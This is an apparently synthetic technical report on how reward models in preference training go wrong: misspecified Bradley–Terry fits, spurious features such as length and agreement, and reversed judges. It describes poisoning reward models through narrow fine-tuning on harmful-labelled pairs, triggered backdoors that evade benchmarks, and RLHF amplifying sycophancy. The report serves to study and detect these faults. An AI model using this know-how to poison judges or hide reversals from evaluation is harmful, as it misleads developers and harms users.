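# Training language models on a wrong judge: reward-model misspecification and the reversed-preference test

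## How a learned judge enters preference training

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the kinds of answer that people prefer. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. Comparisons suit this stage because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

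No team of people can compare every answer that a model produces during training, so developers often use a learned judge instead. In this report, a judge is any learned model that scores answers or predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The trained model depends on the judge's quality, so systematic errors in the judge can move training in a direction that nobody wanted.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces preference training to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of writing a reward function by hand. The modern version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to the survey, keeping the judge separate from the model being trained lets developers fit the judge with ordinary supervised learning,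 test it in isolation, and use it on material that no person has labelled.

### From a prompt to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline. A developer gives a prompt to a fine-tuned language model and draws two answers from it. This model is the reference policy, written π_ref ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each possible answer a probability). A person records which answer is better. After many such comparisons, the developer fits a judge to the labels, then trains a new policy, π, to produce answers that the judge scores highly. The new policy normally starts as a copy of the reference policy.

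Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The human rater prefers the second answer. The training record contains only the prompt, the two answers and one bit for the rater's choice. It does not include whether the rater cared more about the name or the caveat.

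The two answers in this example came from different models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that the answers in a dataset may come from a mixture of models. The policy that produced them may then be unknown, in which case a developer has to estimate it or substitute another. A wrong substitute introduces an error separate from any error in the judge.

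### True preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

Let x be a prompt and y and y′ two answers to it. The true preference function is

g*(x, y, y′) = the probability that a person prefers y to y′, given x.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats preference labels as random because the rater is chosen at random. If 80 people in 100 prefer y to y′, a randomly chosen person's label favours y with probability 0.8, so g*(x, y, y′) is 0.8. The 20 who prefer y′ are not making a mistake. Swapping the answers gives the complement, so g*(x, y′, y) is 0.2.

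A preference model, written ĝ, is a judge that takes both answers and returns an estimate of this probability. A reward model is a judge that takes one answer and returns a single number, r(x, y). To get from numbers to preferences, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that

g*(x, y, y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the first is preferred with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards.

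The developer fits the reward model r to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, they compute the loss −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the other) and adjust the model to lower the average loss. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. The reward model is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score.

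The Bradley–Terry assumption gives each answer a single number, which forces all answers into one ranking, but group preferences can be cyclic. Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, yet no assignment of rewards reproduces all three majorities. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use this point to argue for preference models, which take both answers as input and can represent a cycle.

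Munos and colleagues add that a fitted reward model depends on which policy supplied the compared answers, while a preference model essentially does not. This dependence matters when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, because the fitted rewards are then a compromise between pairs that no single ranking can satisfy together, weighted towards the pairs that appear most often. Preference models also have a weakness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a judge which processes the two answers in sequence can be affected by their order, so its probabilities for the two orders may not add up to one, as the true probabilities must.

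### What the training maximises

With a reward model in hand, the standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is an average over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy: it is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. That quotient, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), is the importance ratio. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and the new policy gives them 80% and 20% of the time, the divergence is 0.19. It is zero when the policies are identical. The number β sets how much reward a given amount of movement must earn.

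According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy because it was trained only on answers like those of the reference policy. The penalty also stops the new policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. It limits how far training can move the policy but holds no information about whether the reward favors the right answers.

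Some methods drop rewards from the goal altogether. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work with total preference, the probability that a person prefers an answer from the trained model to one from the reference policy:

p*(π) = E[g*(x, y, y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ drawn from π_ref.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and people prefer A to B with probability 0.8. The reference policy gives each answer half the time. If a comparison between identical answers counts as one half, a trained policy that gives A 80% of the time has a total preference of 0.59 over the reference. An unchanged policy scores 0.5, and one that always answers A scores 0.65, the maximum possible here.

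Xu and colleagues note that under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy with the highest total preference also has the highest expected reward. This holds if training can reach the policy that always gives the top-rewarded answer. Otherwise, as Munos and colleagues stress, the two policies can differ even with perfect rewards. For example, if a reference policy's answers all have reward 0, a model whose answers all have reward 1 has a total preference of 0.73. Another model gives an answer with reward 10 one time in five and an answer with reward 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is 2, twice as high, but its total preference is only 0.60 because total preference depends little on the size of a win.

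### What each method takes as input

**PPO-based training** takes prompts, a reference policy and a fitted reward model. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small, bounded steps. At each step, the current policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of those that score well after the KL penalty. Human labels are used only beforehand, to fit the reward model, which then scores answers that no person has read.

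**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains the policy using labelled pairs and the reference policy, without a separate judge. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the penalised objective has an exact solution linking reward to the importance ratio, which lets them write the reward-model loss in terms of the policy. The DPO loss for each pair is −log σ(β·h), where h is the log importance ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the other answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to supervised learning, since the policy trains directly on the human data. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, with β times the log importance ratio as the reward.

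**Identity preference optimisation (IPO)** uses the same labelled pairs and reference policy, also without querying a judge during training, but maximises total preference minus a KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that reward-based training under the Bradley–Terry model in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, so a rise in the probability of winning from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. IPO uses the probability itself. Its loss for one pair is (β·h − ½)². With β at 0.1, this loss is smallest when h equals 5 and grows beyond that, while the DPO loss keeps falling. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free" because the loss requires no Bradley–Terry assumption.

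**Training on a general preference model** requires prompts, a reference policy and a judge that compares two answers. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the judge represents each answer as a list of numbers and combines two such lists into a score, the log-odds that the first answer wins. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score, and preferences can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge compares them with one another, and training makes the answers with high average scores more likely. Munos and colleagues use a preference model similarly but train the policy against a changing opponent, to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In both methods, labels are used only to fit the judge, which compares new answers throughout training, as in PPO.

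### Four kinds of error

People often use "noisy" or "bad" feedback to refer to several faults that have different consequences. The pair with g* = 0.8 is enough to distinguish these faults.

A judge with *random error* is wrong because it learned from a limited sample. If its estimate for this pair rests on 100 independent labels, it will typically be off by about 0.04 in either direction. With 10,000 labels, the typical error falls to 0.004. If the judge has the right form, more labels of the same kind shrink this error toward zero.

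A judge is *misspecified* if no amount of data would make it match the truth, or if it is fixed at a wrong value. The cycle of A, B and C shows the first case. The true probability in each comparison is two thirds, but with equal data on all three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry judge gives the three answers equal rewards and predicts 0.5 every time. More labels would not change this. The second case arises when a developer uses a ready-made judge without refitting it. Xu and colleagues also distinguish a false Bradley–Terry assumption, which is an error in the judge's form, from a wrong reward function when the assumption holds.

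A *reversed judge* outputs 1 − g*, so it gives this pair 0.2 and favours the worse answer in every pair where people lean one way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is equivalent to negating the true reward. A reversed judge is an extreme case of a judge fixed at a wrong value, but it is exactly right where people split evenly, and its error grows with their agreement. It also carries the same information as a perfect judge, since subtracting its output from 1 recovers g*. A test that deliberately trains or evaluates a model with such a judge may be called a reversed-preference test, though the term describes a kind of experiment, not an established benchmark.

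*Flipped labels* are recording errors in which the rater chose y but the dataset says y′. The flip rate is the share of labels recorded the wrong way round. A flipped label differs from a minority opinion, because the 20 people in 100 who honestly prefer y′ are part of g*, and a dataset without them would misstate it. It also differs from a careless rater's label. Liu and colleagues model careless raters' choices as following the reward difference only weakly, which pulls the probability towards one half. Even a judge with the correct form, fitted perfectly, will reproduce whatever the flips did to the data.

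At a flip rate of 100%, a well-fitted preference model converges on 1 − g*, which is a reversed judge. But a reversed judge does not imply flipped labels, because it can be used alongside perfectly accurate human labels, which then contradict it on pair after pair.

If the judge is wrong but the labels are sound, a method has a chance of recovering only if it uses the labels. Once its reward model is fixed, PPO optimises an objective that contains no labels, so nothing in that stage can expose the error. The same is true of training on a general preference model. DPO and IPO do not use a separate judge, so reversing it does not affect them, although DPO still does worse if preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. A method that uses both the judge's predictions and the human labels could at least detect that they disagree.

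When the preference labels are wrong, DPO and IPO have no other feedback to learn from, and a judge fitted to the same labels does not provide an independent check. If every label is flipped, the error cannot be detected from the data alone, because the dataset looks exactly like an accurate one from people with the opposite preferences. Recovery then requires outside information, such as how often labels were flipped.

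The judge and the labels are no longer separate when an AI system does the labelling. Liu and colleagues describe this practice, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as replacing the human comparison probability with an AI proxy. DPO on such data does use a judge, but only to produce the labels before training begins. If a reversed judge draws its labels at random from its own probabilities, it labels the worse answer as better 80% of the time for the pair with g* at 0.8, the same rate as flipping every human label would give. If it always picks the answer it rates more likely to win, the rate is 100%.

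## How a judge comes to be systematically wrong

More labels reduce a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. Some systematic errors are present from the start because the judge's form prevents it from matching people's preferences. Others come from the data, and a judge that was sound at first can also develop them later.

### Preferences that no single ranking can fit

In the cycle of A, B and C, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry judge gives all three answers the same reward. It is wrong about every pair, but it does not favour a worse answer over a better one. In a less symmetrical cycle, the best fit can rank a pair the wrong way round.

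Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) construct such a case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. Their example has one prompt and four possible answers. Two agree with the user (A1 and A2) and two correct the user (C1 and C2). The reference policy gives A1 10% of the time, A2 50%, C1 30% and C2 10%. The table shows how often each pair comes up when the policy supplies both answers, how often people prefer the first answer, and what the best-fitting Bradley–Terry judge predicts.

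| Pair | Share of comparisons | True probability that the first wins | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 16% | 0.491 | 0.426 |
| A1 and C1 | 9% | 0.414 | 0.397 |
| A1 and C2 | 3% | 0.126 | 0.502 |
| A2 and C1 | 47% | 0.356 | 0.470 |
| A2 and C2 | 16% | 0.980 | 0.576 |
| C1 and C2 | 9% | 0.056 | 0.605 |

The true preferences contain a cycle, in which A2 beats C2, C2 beats C1, and C1 beats A2. They also violate the Bradley–Terry model's requirement that the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference in reward. If they met it, the log-odds of A1 against C2 would be the sum of those of A1 against C1 and C1 against C2. These are −0.35 and −2.82, which add up to −3.17, but the true figure is −1.94, so no set of four rewards can produce all six probabilities.

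The best compromise assigns rewards of −0.274 to A1, 0.024 to A2, 0.145 to C1 and −0.281 to C2. The worst result is in the last row, where the judge gives C1 a higher reward than C2 even though people prefer C2 94% of the time.

This happens because raising an answer's reward lowers the loss whenever the answer wins more of its comparisons than the rewards predict. At the best fit, predicted and actual wins therefore match for each answer, with every pair counted as often as it occurs. C1 wins 55% of its comparisons, most of them against the very common A2. C2 wins only 42%, because more than half of its comparisons are with A2 and it nearly always loses those. The judge matches these overall win rates and, as a result, gets the direct comparison between C1 and C2 backwards.

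In this example, Shapira and colleagues measure people's preference between the two groups of answers by averaging the log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, weighting each answer by how often the reference policy gives it. The average is +0.316, which favours agreement. If the Bradley–Terry assumption held, the mean reward for agreeing answers would be exactly 0.316 higher than for correcting ones. In the fitted judge, it is about 0.066 lower.

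That change of sign depends on using log-odds, which give heavy weight to lopsided pairs. The positive tilt comes entirely from A2's 98% win rate over C2. In a plain count of wins, with the same weights, the agreeing answers win 48.4% of the time, so people lean very slightly towards correction, as does the judge. The reversal of C1 and C2 is the clearer error because it does not depend on how the groups are summarised.

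Even when preferences contain no cycle, the group of answers that wins more comparisons can have the lower mean reward. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat any correcting answer with probability 0.6, while the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. The agreeing group then wins 54% of comparisons, but its mean reward is about 0.02 below that of the correcting group. A Bradley–Terry judge can fit these preferences perfectly. A developer who checks a judge by comparing the groups' average scores is therefore not testing which group people usually choose.

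Shapira and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage a wrong form can do. If every true and fitted probability between the groups is in the range δ to 1 − δ, the gap in mean reward is at least the log-odds tilt minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the judge's average error on those pairs. With probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, a tilt of 0.316 guarantees the right sign as long as the average error is below about 0.05. In the four-answer example, the average error is about 0.17 and one probability is 0.98, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the right sign. The example is artificial, with numbers chosen to produce the effect. It shows that a judge can still reverse a pair after training on unlimited accurate data, but not how often this happens with real preferences.

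### Features that the labels reward

A preference model that represents all six of those probabilities can still be wrong, because people's choices between answers are an imperfect guide to which answers serve them well. Raters may favour an answer because it is long or confident, or because it agrees with them. A judge that learns this has fitted g* correctly but mismeasures what the developer wanted, such as accuracy or safety.

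Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the reward as a mixture:

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is the probability that an answer is truly acceptable, and s is a spurious feature, which is favored in the preference data but has no real connection to acceptability once the model is in use. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned with quality, and at α = 1 the judge scores only quality.

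Length is a natural candidate for s. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.34 between reward and answer length on preference pairs in one widely used public reward model. This correlation alone does not show that length is spurious, since longer answers may often be better. Wording can also affect the reward. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scored a correct date above an incorrect one. Adding a line to the correct answer warning that it might be misleading, and a line to the incorrect answer calling it helpful and safe, reversed the ranking.

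Agreement with the user is a better-studied candidate. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and generated 128 answers to each, telling the model to support the user in half and to stick to the facts in the other half. They scored the answers with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, a rate that was similar across the three models. Some of the gap may reflect style, because the researchers did not control for length or warmth, and an answer written to support someone is likely to sound more encouraging. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception.

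A spurious feature does not always do harm. In the exact solution of the penalised objective, the new policy's probability for an answer is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

With Gans's mixture in place of r, the exponential splits into one factor for quality and one for the spurious feature s. If good and bad answers have the same distribution of s, the spurious factor averages out, and training still improves quality, but more slowly than it would with α at 1. If high values of s are concentrated among bad answers, however, the spurious factor outweighs the quality factor when β is small enough.

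Gans gives an example with three possible answers and α set to 0.6.

| Answer | Reference probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average acceptability is 0.743. The judge looks accurate on the reference policy's answers. The correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, and the judge ranks the more acceptable answer higher in 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from that policy. Its mistakes all involve the third answer, which is rare. But that answer has the highest reward, so as β falls towards zero, the trained policy comes to give it every time, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

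The path to that limit is worth following, because training helps for a long way before it hurts.

| β | Share of the third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.857 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 100% | 0.400 |

At first, the policy mostly moves from the second answer to the first, which is what the developer wants. The result becomes worse than no training only when β drops below about 0.008. Gans concludes that a larger β is the more cautious choice when the reward may be wrong. The best value in this example is around 0.03, but a developer could find it only by measuring true acceptability, the measurement the judge was meant to replace.

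### Training a sound judge on bad examples

A judge can be wrong because of its form or because of what raters rewarded, but a sound judge can also become wrong through further training. Developers often download a public reward model and adapt it, or use one that somebody else has adapted, so its final training examples may come from a source they know little about.

In their preprint, Puri and Prakash tested how far the effects of a small set of bad examples can spread. They started with two public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. The models' developers had trained them on 26 million preference pairs. Puri and Prakash trained each model further on 1,000 pairs from a single topic, either medicine or finance. Every pair contained a question, a sound answer and a plausible but harmful answer, with the harmful answer labeled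 as better. The two answers were similar in length and hedging, to make it harder for the reward model to tell them apart by style.

The test set had 799 new pairs across eight topics, including law, careers, home safety and relationships. A different language model wrote these pairs, so a judge that had merely learned the first model's habits of style would have gained little from them. Before the extra training, the Llama-based judge gave the sound answer the higher score in all 799 pairs. After training on medical pairs it favoured the harmful answer in 87.6% of them, and after training on financial pairs in 97.6%. (The preprint elsewhere gives 95.5% for the financial version, but its topic-by-topic results average 97.6%.)

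Most of this was transfer to topics that the extra training had not covered. On the seven other topics, the figures were 86.0% and 97.3%. Transfer varied by topic. The judge trained on medical pairs favoured harmful answers in every home-safety pair but in only 55% of relationship pairs. The Qwen-based judge gave similar totals, 91.5% and 95.7%.

Any narrow training might distort a reward model's preferences, whatever the examples contain. To test this, Puri and Prakash trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. This judge preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs. The result supports the view that the bad labels caused most of the reversal, although 9.5% is still well above zero. Part of the 9.5% may come from a flaw in the control data. The politer answers were also longer, less specific and more hedged,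 and the harmful answers in the test set hedge more than the sound ones. When the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of a small added set, the control's rate rose to 19.4%, compared with 92.6% for the judge trained on harmful medical advice.

The size of the scores helps to explain how 1,000 pairs could undo so much earlier training. The original Llama-based judge scored sound answers 37 points higher on average, which under the Bradley–Terry model makes a preference for the sound answer nearly certain. The polite control kept the right order, but its average gap was only 3 points. Narrow training of either sort brought the scores of sound and harmful answers close together, and the harmful labels then reversed their order. The timing fits this account, since after 10 of the 63 training steps the gap had shrunk to 8 or 9 points but the judges still scored the sound answer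 higher in more than 90% of pairs. Puri and Prakash do not claim that the scores must come together before the order can reverse, because they did not try to train a judge while keeping the gap wide.

The retrained judges put harmful answers ahead by about 3 points, whereas exactly reversing the original judge's scores, by outputting 1 − g*, would put them ahead by 37. The retrained judges reverse the order of the answers but have lost most of the original information about how strongly to prefer one to the other. Subtracting their outputs from 1 would not restore that information.

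The same preference pairs shifted ordinary language models toward harmful answers less than they shifted the judges. Puri and Prakash used DPO to train the Llama model underlying the first judge on these pairs, then checked which of the two test answers it gave a higher probability per token. The share of cases in which it favored the harmful answer rose from 24.8% to 66.8% with the medical pairs and 71.2% with the financial ones. For the Qwen model, it rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. The comparison is rough, because a reward model is built to compare answers, while a language model's probabilities also depend on how naturally an answer reads. If it holds, bad preference data does more damage when a developer uses it to train a judge than when they use it to train the policy directly.

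### What the benchmark missed

Puri and Prakash also ran the retrained judges on RewardBench 2, a standard public test of reward models that covers areas including factual accuracy, mathematics, instruction-following and safety. The Llama-based judge scored 83.8% before the extra training, 78.5% after training on the medical pairs and 79.0% after training on the financial ones. Both retrained versions still scored higher than the untouched Qwen-based judge, which scored 77.9%. A developer choosing between these public models by overall score would have picked one that favoured harmful advice in most of the test pairs.

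Accuracy fell more on the benchmark's safety questions, by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but the retrained judges still got 85% and 90% of them right. This is probably because the judges had learned something narrower than a general preference for harmful answers. Their training pairs all contained bad advice that sounded calm and reasonable, and a safety benchmark can contain many harmful answers that look nothing like that. Results on a further 800 pairs, built around eight broad open-ended questions, are consistent with this explanation. The Llama-based judge favoured the harmful answer in 17% of these pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training, with rates on single questions ranging from 0% to 90%.

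An overall benchmark score averages over the kinds of question its designers included, so it can stay high while a judge is wrong about nearly every pair of a kind they left out. Accuracy also depends only on which answer gets the top score, so the collapse in the size of the gaps between scores did not directly affect it. A loss of 5 points might make a developer suspicious if they had tested the same model before the extra training, but someone who downloads only the retrained version has no earlier score to compare.

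The study covers two reward models from one laboratory and trained nearly every configuration only once. Language models wrote both the training and the test pairs from similar instructions, so the transfer between topics may be weaker for questions that real people ask. The study also did not train a policy on a reversed judge, so the effect on a finished language model is an inference. These limits do little to weaken the point about benchmarks, because one judge with a respectable score and a large block of reversed preferences is enough to establish it.

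### Reversed everywhere or only in places

A judge that is reversed on every topic is easy to detect. Suppose a sound judge agrees with human labels on 90% of pairs, so its reversed counterpart agrees on 10%. On 20 labels held out of training, the sound judge should match about 18 and the reversed one about 2. The chance that the reversed judge matches ten or more is less than one in 100,000. On more divisive pairs, where people split 80 to 20, that chance is still only about 0.3%.

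Those 20 labels have to come from outside the process that went wrong. If Puri and Prakash had set aside some of their medical training pairs and tested the retrained judge against the labels as given, it would have appeared almost perfect, because those labels favoured the harmful answer and so did the judge in 99% of the medical test pairs.

Reversal on one topic is much harder to see. If a sound judge has accuracy a, and a fraction f of the test pairs comes from a topic where the judge is reversed, its overall accuracy is

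a − f(2a − 1).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, 10 of which concern medicines, and a judge is right on only one of those 10 but on 90% of the rest.

| Judge | Expected accuracy on the 1,000 general pairs | Expected matches on 20 pairs about medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90.0% | 18 |
| Reversed everywhere | 10.0% | 2 |
| Reversed only on medicines | 89.2% | 2 |

The local reversal lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.9 points, so the loss would not stand out even if the developer knew to expect 90%. The developer would need more than 5,000 general pairs to make the loss twice the typical chance error, but twenty labels on medicines would be enough to reveal the reversal.

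The error also matters more when people's questions differ from the test set. If 30% of their questions are about medicines, the same judge is right on only 66% of comparisons. Errors spread evenly, such as those from randomly swapped labels, do not produce this gap between the test and actual use.

Checking accuracy topic by topic solves the problem only for topics that somebody thought to separate. The first two routes to error don't divide cleanly by topic, because C1 and C2 were answers to the same prompt and the third answer in Gans's example could appear in any topic. Comparing several judges can suggest where to look, though judges trained on the same bad labels may share the same reversal. Deliberate poisoning is the hardest case. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes poisoned reward models that reverse their preferences only when a chosen trigger word appears in the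 prompt. Almost no ordinary test prompts would contain that word, so adding more of them would not reveal the fault.

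## What each training method does with a wrong judge

How much damage a wrong judge does in training depends on whether the method uses it to score new answers or only to write the labels.

### The exact solution and its reversal

For one prompt, the standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. To solve it, define the policy

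π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the second part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π_β. Training multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, which is called an exponential tilt.

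Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reversed judge negates the reward, so the best policy becomes proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(−r(y)/β). In the earlier example, people prefer A to B with probability 0.8, so r(A) − r(B) = log 4, or about 1.39. Because the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the odds of A over B are 4^(1/β) with a sound judge and 4^(−1/β) with a reversed one.

| β | Probability of A, sound judge | Total preference | Probability of A, reversed judge | Total preference |
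|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.65 | under 0.001 | 0.35 |

A larger β keeps the reversed policy closer to the reference, at the price of a smaller gain when the judge is sound. No positive β turns the harm into a gain. This is true beyond the case of two answers, and for any set of policies that includes the reference. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so the policy π that wins under the reversed reward must satisfy

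E_π[−r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[−r].

Rearranging this shows that the true expected reward has fallen by at least β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). At β = 1 in the example, that minimum is 0.19 and the actual fall is 0.42.

A developer who watches only the judge's scores will see nothing wrong. At β = 0.5, a sound judge estimates its policy's total preference at 0.63. The reversed judge gives the same estimate for a policy whose true total preference is 0.37.

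The gains and losses in the table are equal only because the reference policy gives A half the time. A reference policy that is already good can lose much more from a reversed judge than it can gain from a sound one. If it gave A 90% of the time, a sound judge at β = 0.5 would raise that to 99%, while a reversed one would lower it to 36%.

When a developer trains on a general preference model, with the reference policy as a fixed opponent, the same formula applies, with each answer's probability of beating a reference answer in place of its reward. Here those probabilities are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, and a reversed judge swaps them. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives A with 95% probability under the sound judge and 5% under the reversed one. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/β), but under the reversed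 judge the change is still in the wrong direction.

The formula describes the policy that training moves toward, but an actual run may stop before reaching it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, measured this gap at OpenAI using a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They estimated the best attainable reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million continuations, PPO was still well short of that optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap. A reversed run that stops early should therefore do less harm than the table implies.

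The judge's score r matters only through the ratio r/β, so how much protection a given β offers depends on the scale of the scores. Puri and Prakash's retrained judges scored harmful answers only about 3 points higher than sound ones on average, but at β = 1 that gap would multiply the odds of a harmful answer relative to a sound one by about 20.

### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model on a reversed reward. They were teaching a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Labellers chose the happiest of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the policy on the usual penalised reward, R = r − β log(π/π_ref).

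While reorganising their code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then favoured negative sentiment, but the model still wrote natural language.

Two flips would not obviously leave the text fluent. If each term of R had changed sign once, the objective would have become −r + β log(π/π_ref), which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. The best policy under that objective always gives the single answer y that maximizes −r(y) + β log(1/π_ref(y)). The continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and random strings are by far the least likely continuations under the reference, so the optimum would be gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues say that flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text.

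The paper's account makes sense if the bug reversed the sign of all of R, including the penalty, and also reversed the penalty's own sign. The penalty would then have changed sign twice and kept its normal effect, leaving −r − β log(π/π_ref), the reversed objective derived above. This is a reconstruction, because the paper does not include the faulty code.

For this task, the team asked labellers to judge tone and relied mainly on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so reversing the tone score did not remove the pressure towards coherence. The team also told labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, and this determined what counted as the worst possible text. The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

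A modest KL divergence allows such a result. If a policy gives only answers of one kind, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, its divergence is log(1/s), where s is the share of reference answers that are of that kind. In their main sentiment experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach a divergence of 10. A policy at that divergence could write only a kind of text that the reference produces about once in 22,000 attempts. They do not give the setting for the faulty run.

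The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the Andon cord that lets Toyota's factory workers halt a production line. They attribute the fault to the code and give no sign that the labels or the reward model were wrong. Testing that reward model on held-out human labels would therefore probably have found nothing, whereas reading a few of the policy's outputs would have exposed the error at once. The episode is an anecdote with no comparison run or measurements, and nobody designed it as a reversed-preference test.

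### Removing the judge from training

The DPO and IPO losses don't include a separate judge, so reversing one doesn't change the policy they learn from human labels. With unlimited labels on the pair A and B, DPO's loss is smallest when σ(β·h) = 0.8, or β·h = log 4, where h is the log importance ratio of A minus that of B. The penalised objective gives the same policy when it uses the true reward. IPO's loss is smallest at β·h = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

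That protection disappears if the reversed judge writes the labels. The table shows the probability that a model trained with each method then gives to the better answer, A.

| Source of the labels | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Reversed judge, drawing labels from its probabilities | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
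| Reversed judge, always choosing its favourite | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

In the second row, DPO gives exactly the same result as PPO-based training on the reversed reward, so moving the judge from the training loop to the labelling stage makes no difference there.

The last row is worse for DPO because all the labels now favour B. DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards B, so at every value of β the optimum gives A zero probability, although a real run would stop before reaching it. IPO's loss has its minimum at β·h = −0.5, which limits the movement. But β has a different scale in the two losses, so IPO's milder figures don't show that it is safer in general. At β = 0.1, labels drawn from the reversed judge's probabilities would reduce A's probability to 5% under IPO too. Xu and colleagues mention variants of DPO designed for datasets with flipped labels, but the ordinary loss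 doesn't correct for them.

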